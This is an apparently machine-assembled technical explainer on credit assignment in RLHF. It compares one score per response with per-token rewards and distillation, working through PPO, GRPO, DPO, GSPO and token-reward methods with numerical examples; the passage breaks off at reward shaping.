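# Token-level and response-level rewards in RLHF, and distillation as a way to optimise token by token

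## How RLHF scores a response and how distillation trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) and is now one part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Usually, a second model gives each finished response a single score, the response-level reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A response can be hundreds of words long, and a single score doesn't show which of them made it high or low. Researchers have therefore looked for token-level rewards, which score each small piece of text separately. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's predictions for each token, is one way to train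 on such scores.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a model might answer the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital is Canberra." If every word counts as one token, the response has six tokens: "The", "capital", "is", "Canberra", the full stop, and an end-of-sequence token that closes the response.

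The model picks these tokens in order. At each step it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response tokens produced so far, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose that after "The capital is" the logits are 2 for "Sydney", 1 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Melbourne", and all the others are low enough to ignore. The probabilities are then about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035, so the model will usually pick "Sydney", which is the wrong city.

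In reinforcement learning, this rule from prefixes to probabilities is called a policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as all the text so far and the action as the next token. The action's only effect is to add that token to the state. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and much of the mathematics of token-level training depends on this sum.

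### Turning comparisons into a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT and that later work followed. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards the responses that the reward model scored highly.

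A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns one number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a complete response y. People supply comparisons, though, and not numbers. The Bradley–Terry model bridges the gap by assuming that the probability of a person preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

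Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps zero to one half. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs that people have judged:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the reward model scores the Canberra answer at 1.5 and the answer "The capital is Sydney." at −0.5, the difference is 2. The predicted chance that a person prefers the Canberra answer is then 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13, and training would raise the Canberra answer's score relative to the other. Adding ten to both scores would not change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

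The resulting score roughly approximates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' preferences and tested them on others'. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out labellers' preferences, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

### The objective, and when the reward arrives

Because the score is only a proxy, RLHF does not simply maximise it. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is usually the policy's own starting point after the demonstrations:

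maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The average is over prompts and the responses that the policy π generates. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert notes that many developers who train models on reasoning problems with checkable answers now switch the penalty off.

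The two parts of the objective reach the policy at different moments. The reward model needs a complete response, so its score arrives with the final token. The penalty is a log-probability ratio, and it splits into one charge per token. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an experimental comparison of preference-training methods, the reward for token t is

−β · [ log π(yₜ | prefix) − log π_ref(yₜ | prefix) ]

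for every token, plus r(x, y) if t is the last one. Suppose that training has so far raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.26 to 0.5 and left the other tokens of the response alone. With β = 0.05, the default in that study, "Canberra" incurs a charge of 0.05 × log(0.5 / 0.26), or about 0.03. The end-of-sequence token receives the full 1.5 and the remaining tokens receive nothing. Nothing in this sequence of rewards marks "Canberra" as the word that made the answer right; the only number attached to it is a small fine.

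### Return, value, baseline and advantage

Reinforcement learning uses four quantities to turn those rewards into a training signal for each token. The return from a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The value function gives the policy's expected return from a given prefix. A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return to make updates less noisy, and it leaves their average direction unchanged as long as it does not depend on the token chosen. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus the policy's expected return from that prefix. In practice, algorithms estimate the advantage as a return minus a baseline.

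Each update then changes the log-probability of every token in the response in proportion to that token's estimated advantage, raising it if the advantage is positive and lowering it if the advantage is negative. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of these algorithms, can treat the whole response as one action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) take the response's total reward, including penalties, subtract a baseline such as the running average of past rewards, and apply the result to every token. In one variant, they draw several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others.

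Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the value of every prefix. Its advantages can therefore differ from token to token, by an amount that depends on a setting between 0 and 1 in generalized advantage estimation. At 0, the advantage is the token's own reward plus the change in estimated value the token causes. At 1, it is the actual return minus the estimated value. Raising the setting makes updates less steady but reduces the effect of the value network's errors. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 0.95. Once an update has moved a token's probability far enough in the desired direction, commonly by a fifth, PPO stops training the policy to move it further.

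Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token of a response gets the same advantage, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

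The numbers below come from applying these rules to the Canberra answer. The calculations assume a REINFORCE baseline of 0.5, a value network that estimates 0.5 before the city name and 1.5 after it, and a GRPO group of four responses, two naming Canberra and two naming Sydney.

| Token | Reward | Return | Estimated value of prefix | REINFORCE advantage | PPO, setting 0 | PPO, setting 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
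| The | 0 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| capital | 0 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| is | 0 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Canberra | −0.03 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| . | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| end | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only PPO at setting 0 singles out "Canberra", and it does so because the example assumes a perfect value network. A real value network has to learn its estimates from the same end-of-response scores.

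### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

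r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models:

loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Minimising the DPO loss trains the policy directly on stored pairs of responses, without sampling new ones. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and is weighted more heavily when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

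In the running example, the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.26 to 0.5 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.705 to 0.45, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.640. The words "The capital is" don't affect the loss, because they follow the same prefixes in both responses and contribute the same amount to each log-ratio. The log-ratio scaled by β is the implicit reward, which splits into one term per token, as the KL penalty does.

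### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer trains the student only to predict "Canberra" after "The capital is". A teacher gives a probability for each candidate, perhaps 0.90 for "Canberra", 0.08 for "Sydney" and 0.02 for "Melbourne", so the student also learns how good the alternatives are.

The student needs a measure of mismatch to reduce, and the KL divergence can run in either direction. With q for the teacher's probabilities and π for the student's, at a single prefix:

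forward KL = Σ q · log( q / π )

reverse KL = Σ π · log( π / q )

where each sum runs over the vocabulary. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it punishes the student for neglecting what the teacher favours. Reverse KL weights by the student's own probability and punishes it for favouring what the teacher thinks unlikely. If the student still holds the original probabilities of 0.26, 0.705 and 0.035, forward KL comes to 0.93, and nearly all of the pressure comes from the missing probability on "Canberra". Reverse KL is 1.23, and its pressure comes from the excess on "Sydney".

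Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student cannot. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL spreads the student's probability across both peaks and puts a good deal of it in the valley between them. Minimising reverse KL concentrates the student's probability on one peak and misses the other.

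Distillation methods also differ in the prefixes at which they compare the student with the teacher. Off-policy distillation uses responses from another source, such as the teacher or a stored dataset. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each prefix. If the student has written "The capital is Sydney", a stored answer containing "Canberra" doesn't show how to continue from there, but a teacher can still assign probabilities to a full stop or the start of a correction. This matters for long outputs because, according to earlier work on imitation learning that Song and Zheng review, a learner with a small error rate ε on the expert's own states can, in the worst case, fall behind the expert by an amount that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps. Training on the learner's states reduces that growth if the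 expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A language-model teacher may not be able to, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable one can give misleading guidance after a faulty prefix.

On-policy distillation usually goes with reverse KL, since both average over the student's own behaviour, though nothing forces the pairing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use it to show how close this form of distillation is to RLHF. The student minimises the average of log π(y | x) − log q(y | x) over its own responses. Subtracting log π_ref(y | x) from both terms leaves the total unchanged and turns the problem into

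maximise: average of log [ q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref )

This is the RLHF objective with β equal to 1 and the teacher's log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Unlike that score, the log-ratio has a term for every token. In the simplest version of the update, the signal at a sampled token is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. In the example, this is +1.24 for "Canberra" and −2.18 for "Sydney", and it is available as soon as the word appears. The teacher does not need to be a larger or more capable model. *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs one by combining a preference-trained model with a reference model.

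## What one score per response does to individual tokens

Response-level rewards are often criticised because training on them discourages good tokens in poor responses and encourages bad tokens in good ones. This is true of any single response, but researchers disagree about whether it matters once training has averaged over thousands of responses.

### The same factor for every token

Leave the KL penalty aside and suppose that training only has to raise the policy's average score on a prompt:

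average score = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that this average rises fastest. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, it can be written as an average over sampled responses:

gradient = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Splitting log π(y | x) into its per-token terms gives

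gradient = average of r(x, y) · [ ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

The score is outside the bracket, so it multiplies every token's term equally. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) calls this the scalar-broadcast assumption. In the running example, "The capital is Sydney." scores −0.5, and an update on that answer alone pushes down the probabilities of "The", "capital" and "is" with the same factor as that of "Sydney".

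The same factor moves some tokens more than others. With a softmax output, the gradient on a token's own logit is the factor times one minus the token's probability. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.705, so its multiplier is 0.295. A full stop that the model already considers 99% likely has a multiplier of 0.01. Near-certain tokens therefore hardly move, and the single score, good or bad, mostly affects positions where the model was undecided.

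### A hundred coin flips

When a whole response gets one score, training can push a good token down almost as often as it pushes it up. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, the policy is equally likely to pick a good token (+1) or a bad one (−1) at each position, independently of the rest, and the score is the sum. Training pushes a good token down if the score is negative, which happens when the other 99 tokens add up to −3 or less. The chance of that is 42%. In another 8% of cases the others add up to −1, so the score is zero and there is no push. In the remaining 50% the score is positive and training pushes the token up.

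The average push is still correct because the contributions of the other 99 tokens average out to zero. Responses with the good token in this position score +1 on average, and responses with the bad token score −1. But in any single response, the other tokens add random noise with a standard deviation of √99, or about 10, which is ten times the size of the signal. Averaging over n responses divides the noise by √n, so it takes about 4 × 99, or roughly 400, responses for the average push to be two standard errors from zero, whereas one response would be enough if each token had its own accurate reward.

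| Tokens in the response | Good token in a negative-scoring response | Tied score | Good token in a positive-scoring response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 36 |
| 100 | 42% | 8% | 50% | 396 |
| 1,000 | 47% | 3% | 50% | 3,996 |
| 10,000 | 49% | 1% | 50% | 39,996 |

The number of responses grows in proportion to their length. Each response also contains more tokens, so the total number of generated tokens grows with the square of the length, from about 40,000 for 100-token responses to 4 million for 1,000-token responses.

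Real text requires fewer responses than this, because most positions are not coin flips, and a token that the policy would have chosen anyway adds no randomness to the score. If only 20 of the 100 positions are coin flips, the requirement falls from 396 responses to 76. A model also shares its parameters across positions and prompts, so it doesn't have to learn about each position separately.

### Noise, and where bias comes in

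As with the coin flips, averaging the score over everything the policy might write after a given prefix and next token gives the expected return of choosing that token. A baseline doesn't change the average update, which is therefore the same as if each token were weighted by its true advantage. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows algebraically that weighting every token by the response's score minus a prompt-level baseline gives a gradient of the same form as the classical one. The single score gives an unbiased but high-variance estimate.

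This holds only while the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. Developers often generate a large batch, split it into parts and update on each part in turn, so the later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. The exact correction multiplies each response's score by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens and varies widely, so common algorithms apply a separate ratio to each token instead.

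*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows when token-by-token updates are a valid approximation to the exact update. If each token's ratio is 1 plus a small number, the product of the ratios is roughly 1 plus the sum of those small numbers, and the token-by-token update matches the exact one to first order. With 100 tokens and a ratio of 1.001 at each, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With a ratio of 1.01, the product is 2.70 and the approximation gives 2. This error is bias, so more samples will not remove it. The same error arises when the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, as they commonly do.

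### What baselines and critics repair

Subtracting a baseline from every score removes the noise caused by a high or low average score. Suppose the reward model in the coin-flip example added 50 to every score. Almost every response would then push all of its tokens up, and a good token would gain on a bad one only because its pushes were slightly larger. The number of responses needed would rise from about 400 to about 10,400. Subtracting a baseline of 50 would bring it back to about 400, but no lower, because the remaining noise comes from the other tokens in the same response.

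Comparing responses within a group sets a separate baseline for each prompt, so a response does not get credit just because its prompt was easy. It also cancels the updates to shared openings. In the earlier GRPO group, two answers named Canberra and had an advantage of +1, and two named Sydney and had −1. All four began "The capital is", so the updates to those words add up to zero. The updates to the full stops do not cancel. The full stop after "Canberra" gets +1 and the one after "Sydney" gets −1, though neither affected the score. Once responses diverge, comparing them does not distinguish decisive tokens from incidental ones.

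PPO's value network, also called its critic, could in principle remove all of this noise. With a perfect critic and the advantage setting at 1, subtracting the estimated value of the prefix removes the luck of all earlier tokens, leaving only the luck of later ones. The first of the 100 tokens would still need 396 responses, but the ninetieth would need 40. At setting 0, the change in value at each token would be exactly +1 or −1, with no noise.

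In practice, critics can be too inaccurate to help. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using PPO with λ, which controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates, set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The model reached a lower reward at each lower setting. Lower settings rely more on the critic, so its errors apparently did more harm than the noise it removed would have done. Zheng, Lin and colleagues left critics out of their study because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to get reliable ones by a general and scalable method. A critic is also usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of compute to train and memory to store.

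### Measured harm

The coin-flip example shows that noise is expected, but not how much damage it does in a real model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured one form of damage in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions from three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, applied a single GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. It barely rose for many questions, and it fell for a good share of the questions given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, even though the update should raise it.

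To find the cause, they repeated the update with the negative advantages set to zero, so that it only encouraged correct answers. The gains were much larger, and on many of the worst-affected questions they were several times larger. The wrong answers to these questions were nearly right. One question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed all ten primes correctly, but left out 29 when picking the odd ones and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct list as heavily as the mistake. Since the model represents similar passages in similar ways, this also lowered the probability of the same list in the correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools and identifies the same risk when wrong responses closely resemble right ones.

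Full training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties for wrong answers gave an average accuracy of 39.84% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.14% for ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues then kept the penalties but removed or reduced them on the tokens they estimated did most to lower the probability of correct answers. In the single-update test, this raised the probability of correct answers far more than doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. After full training, average accuracy was 41.94%.

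The single-update result is more convincing than the final scores. Most of the selective method's 0.8-point gain over GRPO came from solving one more problem on AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, which has only 30 problems. On a 3-billion-parameter model the gain was 2.4 points, and essentially all of it came from five extra problems on another small benchmark. The selective method did have the higher average in all five comparisons. The single-update test is also limited, because an update can lower the probability of the correct answers that were sampled while raising the probability of answering correctly in some other way.

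Combining several rewards into one score causes a different problem. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where separate programs check separate requirements, such as a tool call's format and its choice of function. The paper's main baseline, GDPO, standardises each reward within its group, adds the results and gives every token the total. If a response has perfect arguments but is missing a tag, the missing tag therefore lowers the score of the argument tokens too.

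Their method, MRTPO, starts from the same advantages but distributes each one unevenly across the tokens. The policy computes the probability of each token in its response twice, once with the information that a checker uses and once without it. Tokens whose probabilities shift most get more of that checker's advantage. Half of each advantage is spread evenly, and the other half is weighted by this shift. The weights average one over the response, so the total credit stays the same.

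The largest effect was on learning the format in the tool-calling task. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO produced the required format in 97% of test cases, against 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. The format depends on a few tags, and under uniform credit those tags receive only a small share of their own reward, mixed with the rewards meant for other tokens. GDPO caught up soon afterwards. The median run reached a training format reward of 0.8 after 13 steps with MRTPO and 19 with GDPO, and final accuracy differed by less than two points.

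Zhai and colleagues also tested whether MRTPO's gain over GDPO came from where it placed the credit. A 7-billion-parameter model generating database queries averaged 71.55% accuracy with GDPO and 73.15% with MRTPO. When they shuffled the same MRTPO weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy dropped to 71.03%. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens receive the credit, not just that the credit is uneven. The extra rereading made each training step take 10–20% longer.

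They also conclude that the gain grows with the number of rewards, as the noise argument implies, but the evidence is weaker. With two rewards, MRTPO ended close to GDPO. With three, it gained 1.3 and 1.6 points on two models. With five to thirteen, it gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, which tests instructions unlike those in training. But averaged over all the instruction-following measures, it gained 1.2 and 0.7 points, no more than with three rewards. The tasks also differ in many ways besides the number of rewards.

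Distillation can give a signal at every token, but this is no advantage if the policy is trained towards a worse target. The same experiments tested a method in which the policy imitates a copy of itself that has seen a reference solution. On database queries, this method averaged 59.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model, well below GDPO's 67.3%, and roughly matched GDPO with the 7-billion-parameter model.

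### The case for scoring whole responses

Response-level training became the standard method despite these problems, and convenience is not the only argument for it. Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that the worry about variance came from traditional reinforcement learning, which starts from a random policy. RLHF starts from a trained language model that puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so there are few real decisions to assign credit for. In their runs, PPO's clipping, which limits large updates, applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

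They tested the argument on summarisation and dialogue, using GPT-4 to judge whether each model output beat a reference text. The table gives the win rates in percent. "Token-level policy gradient" treats each token as an action and uses a learned baseline for each prefix.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, whole response as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
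| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with groups of four | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

PPO's poor result on dialogue with Llama is suspicious, since its replies had shrunk to 16.5 tokens on average, against 47 for REINFORCE. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and they show no gain from treating each token as an action. The gain came from sampling more responses per prompt, an expected way to reduce noise without token scores. But these responses were tens of tokens long, where the noise is mildest, and every method in the table learned from a score at the end. The experiment therefore counts against learned critics on short responses, but it did not test accurate token rewards.

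Working with much longer responses, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team developed *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), which the team used to train its Qwen3 models. They argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". GRPO breaks this rule when it reuses a batch, because it multiplies each token's contribution to the update by that token's own probability ratio. Such corrections depend on averaging over many samples, but each ratio is based on a single sampled token, so it mostly adds noise, which builds up with length. They report that this can make a model collapse beyond recovery.

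GSPO replaces GRPO's separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the response. If one token in a hundred doubles in probability and the rest don't change, GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2, and its clipping doesn't limit that ratio if the response scored badly. GSPO gives all hundred tokens a ratio of 1.007. On a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO trained stably and got better results than GRPO on mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens.

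This is strong evidence about how to reuse old responses, but weaker evidence about credit assignment, because GRPO and GSPO both start from one advantage per response. GSPO removes differences in token weights that were pure noise, but it still pushes every token in a response equally, which is why *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for treating a whole chain of reasoning as a single unit. A response-level ratio is compatible with a different advantage for each token, and the GSPO paper describes a variant that uses both.

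Later experiments weaken the case for the matching principle. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with a version that drops the response-level ratio and keeps only the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlap. In experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng, Lin and colleagues, also at Qwen, found that the basic policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable option when every update used fresh responses.

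The broadest defence is theoretical. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare outcome supervision, which gives only the total reward for a sequence of steps, with process supervision, which gives a reward for every step. They prove that learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data as sequences lengthen, under standard assumptions about coverage. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the known totals. The error in predicting how well a new policy will do is then at most proportional to

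H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded sequences, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage: how much more often the new policy takes any given step than the policy that produced the data.

It is surprising that this works, because errors in individual rewards can cancel out in the total. A fitted reward could be 5 too high early on and 5 too low later, and every sum would still be right. The proof relies on different sequences passing through the same state. If many beginnings lead to one state and share the same possible endings, the endings cannot cancel a different error for each beginning.

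Text lacks this structure because the state is the entire prefix, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models at the token level, C essentially becomes coverage of whole responses, which can grow exponentially with length. The two kinds of supervision are still comparable under the theorem, but both may need impossible amounts of data. The polynomial factors also matter. Under this bound, ten times as many steps can require a thousand times as much data in the worst case.

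In earlier experiments reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), however, reward models trained on step-by-step judgements were better at picking the best of 500 solutions than models trained on outcomes, at every amount of data tested. These experiments compared ways of choosing among finished answers, not ways of training a policy. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such gap comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. If they are right, their result is also encouraging for token-level methods, because their proof turns response scores into step scores.

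Token scores can also make training worse if they are inaccurate. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a single score produces noisy gradients, but points out that people judge responses by their claims, tone and other properties of whole sentences, so a preference between two responses contains little information about an individual comma. Splitting a noisy score into a hundred token scores may therefore magnify its errors. To limit this, the method first divides the score among sentences, then allows only limited adjustment within each one.

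### Signs that the single score is the bottleneck

A noisy or collapsing run doesn't prove that the single score is at fault, because training on outdated responses produces the same symptoms. The easiest check is to generate fresh responses for every update and make sure that the training and generation software compute the same probabilities. If the run becomes stable, the problem came from reusing old responses.

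The share of groups with both good and bad responses is the next thing to check, because when all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and there is no credit to assign. In the tool-calling runs of Zhai and colleagues, the share of groups with varying correctness fell from 61% in the first ten steps to about 10%. At that point, harder prompts are likely to help more than better credit assignment.

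If there are plenty of mixed groups, the coin-flip arithmetic suggests a test of whether noise is limiting learning. If it is, gradients computed from two halves of the same batch should differ widely. The difference should shrink with more responses per prompt and be larger for prompts with long answers. If four times as many responses don't bring the gradients closer together, or do so without speeding up learning, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the reward model.

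The experiments above show two more specific signs. The first, found by Deng and colleagues, is that correct answers become less likely after a single update, and the drop disappears when the penalties on wrong answers are switched off. The second is that the model fails to learn a requirement that depends on a few tokens, such as a closing tag, while the overall reward rises. Detecting this requires plotting each reward separately, because the sum hides it.

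The most direct test of token-level credit is to train with token weights and compare the result with a control run that uses the same weights shuffled. If the weights don't help, the weighting method may be at fault. Many developers train with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. Lafuente-Mercado argues that common ways of weighting tokens can degenerate in this setting, becoming almost uniform or settling on a few irrelevant positions. Developers can check for this with the effective-token ratio, 1 / (T · Σ w²), where T is the number of tokens and the weights w add up to one. The ratio is 1 when the weights are uniform and 1/T when a single token has all the weight. A run with a ratio close to 1 is nearly the same as uniform training, so its failure to improve isn't evidence about whether token-level credit works.

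## Ways to obtain a score for each token

### Asking people to mark the errors

The most direct way to find out which part of a response is bad is to ask people to mark it. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this for long answers to factual questions in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and combined the rewards in a weighted sum.

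Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to the question. The model trained on these marks made fewer errors of every kind than one trained on whole-response preferences. Workers agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained an error, but rarely on exactly where the error began and ended. The rewards therefore cover phrases, sentences or the whole answer rather than single tokens.

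### Dividing up a reward model's score

Other methods divide an existing reward model's score among the tokens, so they need no new labels. Suppose the prompt is "How was the film?" and the reward model gives positive replies higher scores. It scores "Not bad" at 0.8 and "Not good" at −0.9. Each reply consists of two word tokens and an end-of-sequence token, which doesn't affect the score here. The model also scores the fragments "Not" at −0.4, "bad" at −1 and "good" at 1, and an empty reply at 0.

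The method that needs the least extra computation, almost none, reuses the attention weights that the reward model computes when it scores a response. These weights are positive numbers that determine how much each position contributes to the model's next layer of processing. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the last layer's weights at the position where the model computes its score, rescales them to add up to one over the response, and gives each token that fraction of the score. The policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens. Every token's share also has the same sign as the total, so a good phrase in a response with a negative score is still penalised.

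Differences between successive scores can be positive or negative. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give token t the reward

r(x, y up to t) − r(x, y up to t − 1)

In the example, "Not" gets −0.4 and "bad" gets 1.2. This takes little extra compute because the reward model processes the whole response anyway, and only its output layer has to run at every position. Wu and colleagues had already applied the same idea to sentences to make GPT-2 less toxic. The toxicity of the worst of four outputs averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score per output, and 0.081 after training with the score difference for each sentence.

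A toxicity classifier can reasonably judge half a paragraph, but a reward model is trained on finished responses. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) argues that partial responses lie outside the reward model's training distribution, so it scores them inaccurately. For example, the −0.4 for "Not" is the score of a reply that hardly anyone would send.

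Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the words of the response in a random order, with blanks for those still missing. A word's share is the average change in score when it arrives. With v(S) for the score of a set S of words and N for the number of words, the share of word i is

Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

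where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. If "Not" arrives first, the score changes by −0.4. If it arrives after "bad", the score rises from −1 to 0.8, a change of 1.8. The average is 0.7, which leaves 0.1 for "bad". Shapley values therefore give most of the credit to "Not", whereas prefix differences give it to "bad".

Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible set of words, or about nine quadrillion scores for a 53-token summary. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that groups words by grammar and adds or removes other groups whole, so the number of scores needed grows only with the square of the length. Even so, 1,000 training steps with a 1-billion-parameter model took 48 GPU hours. In one run of each, dividing the score among phrases instead of tokens reached a similar reward in 7 GPU hours. Zhang's objection also applies to SCAR, since a response full of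 blanks is hardly closer to the reward model's training data than a prefix is. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can score partial text.

### Testing whether the goal has changed

Token rewards can make learning faster but lead the policy to a different goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a family of extra rewards that avoids this, known as potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each prefix a number, called its potential, and add this to the reward for each token:

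F = γ · Φ(prefix after the token) − Φ(prefix before it)

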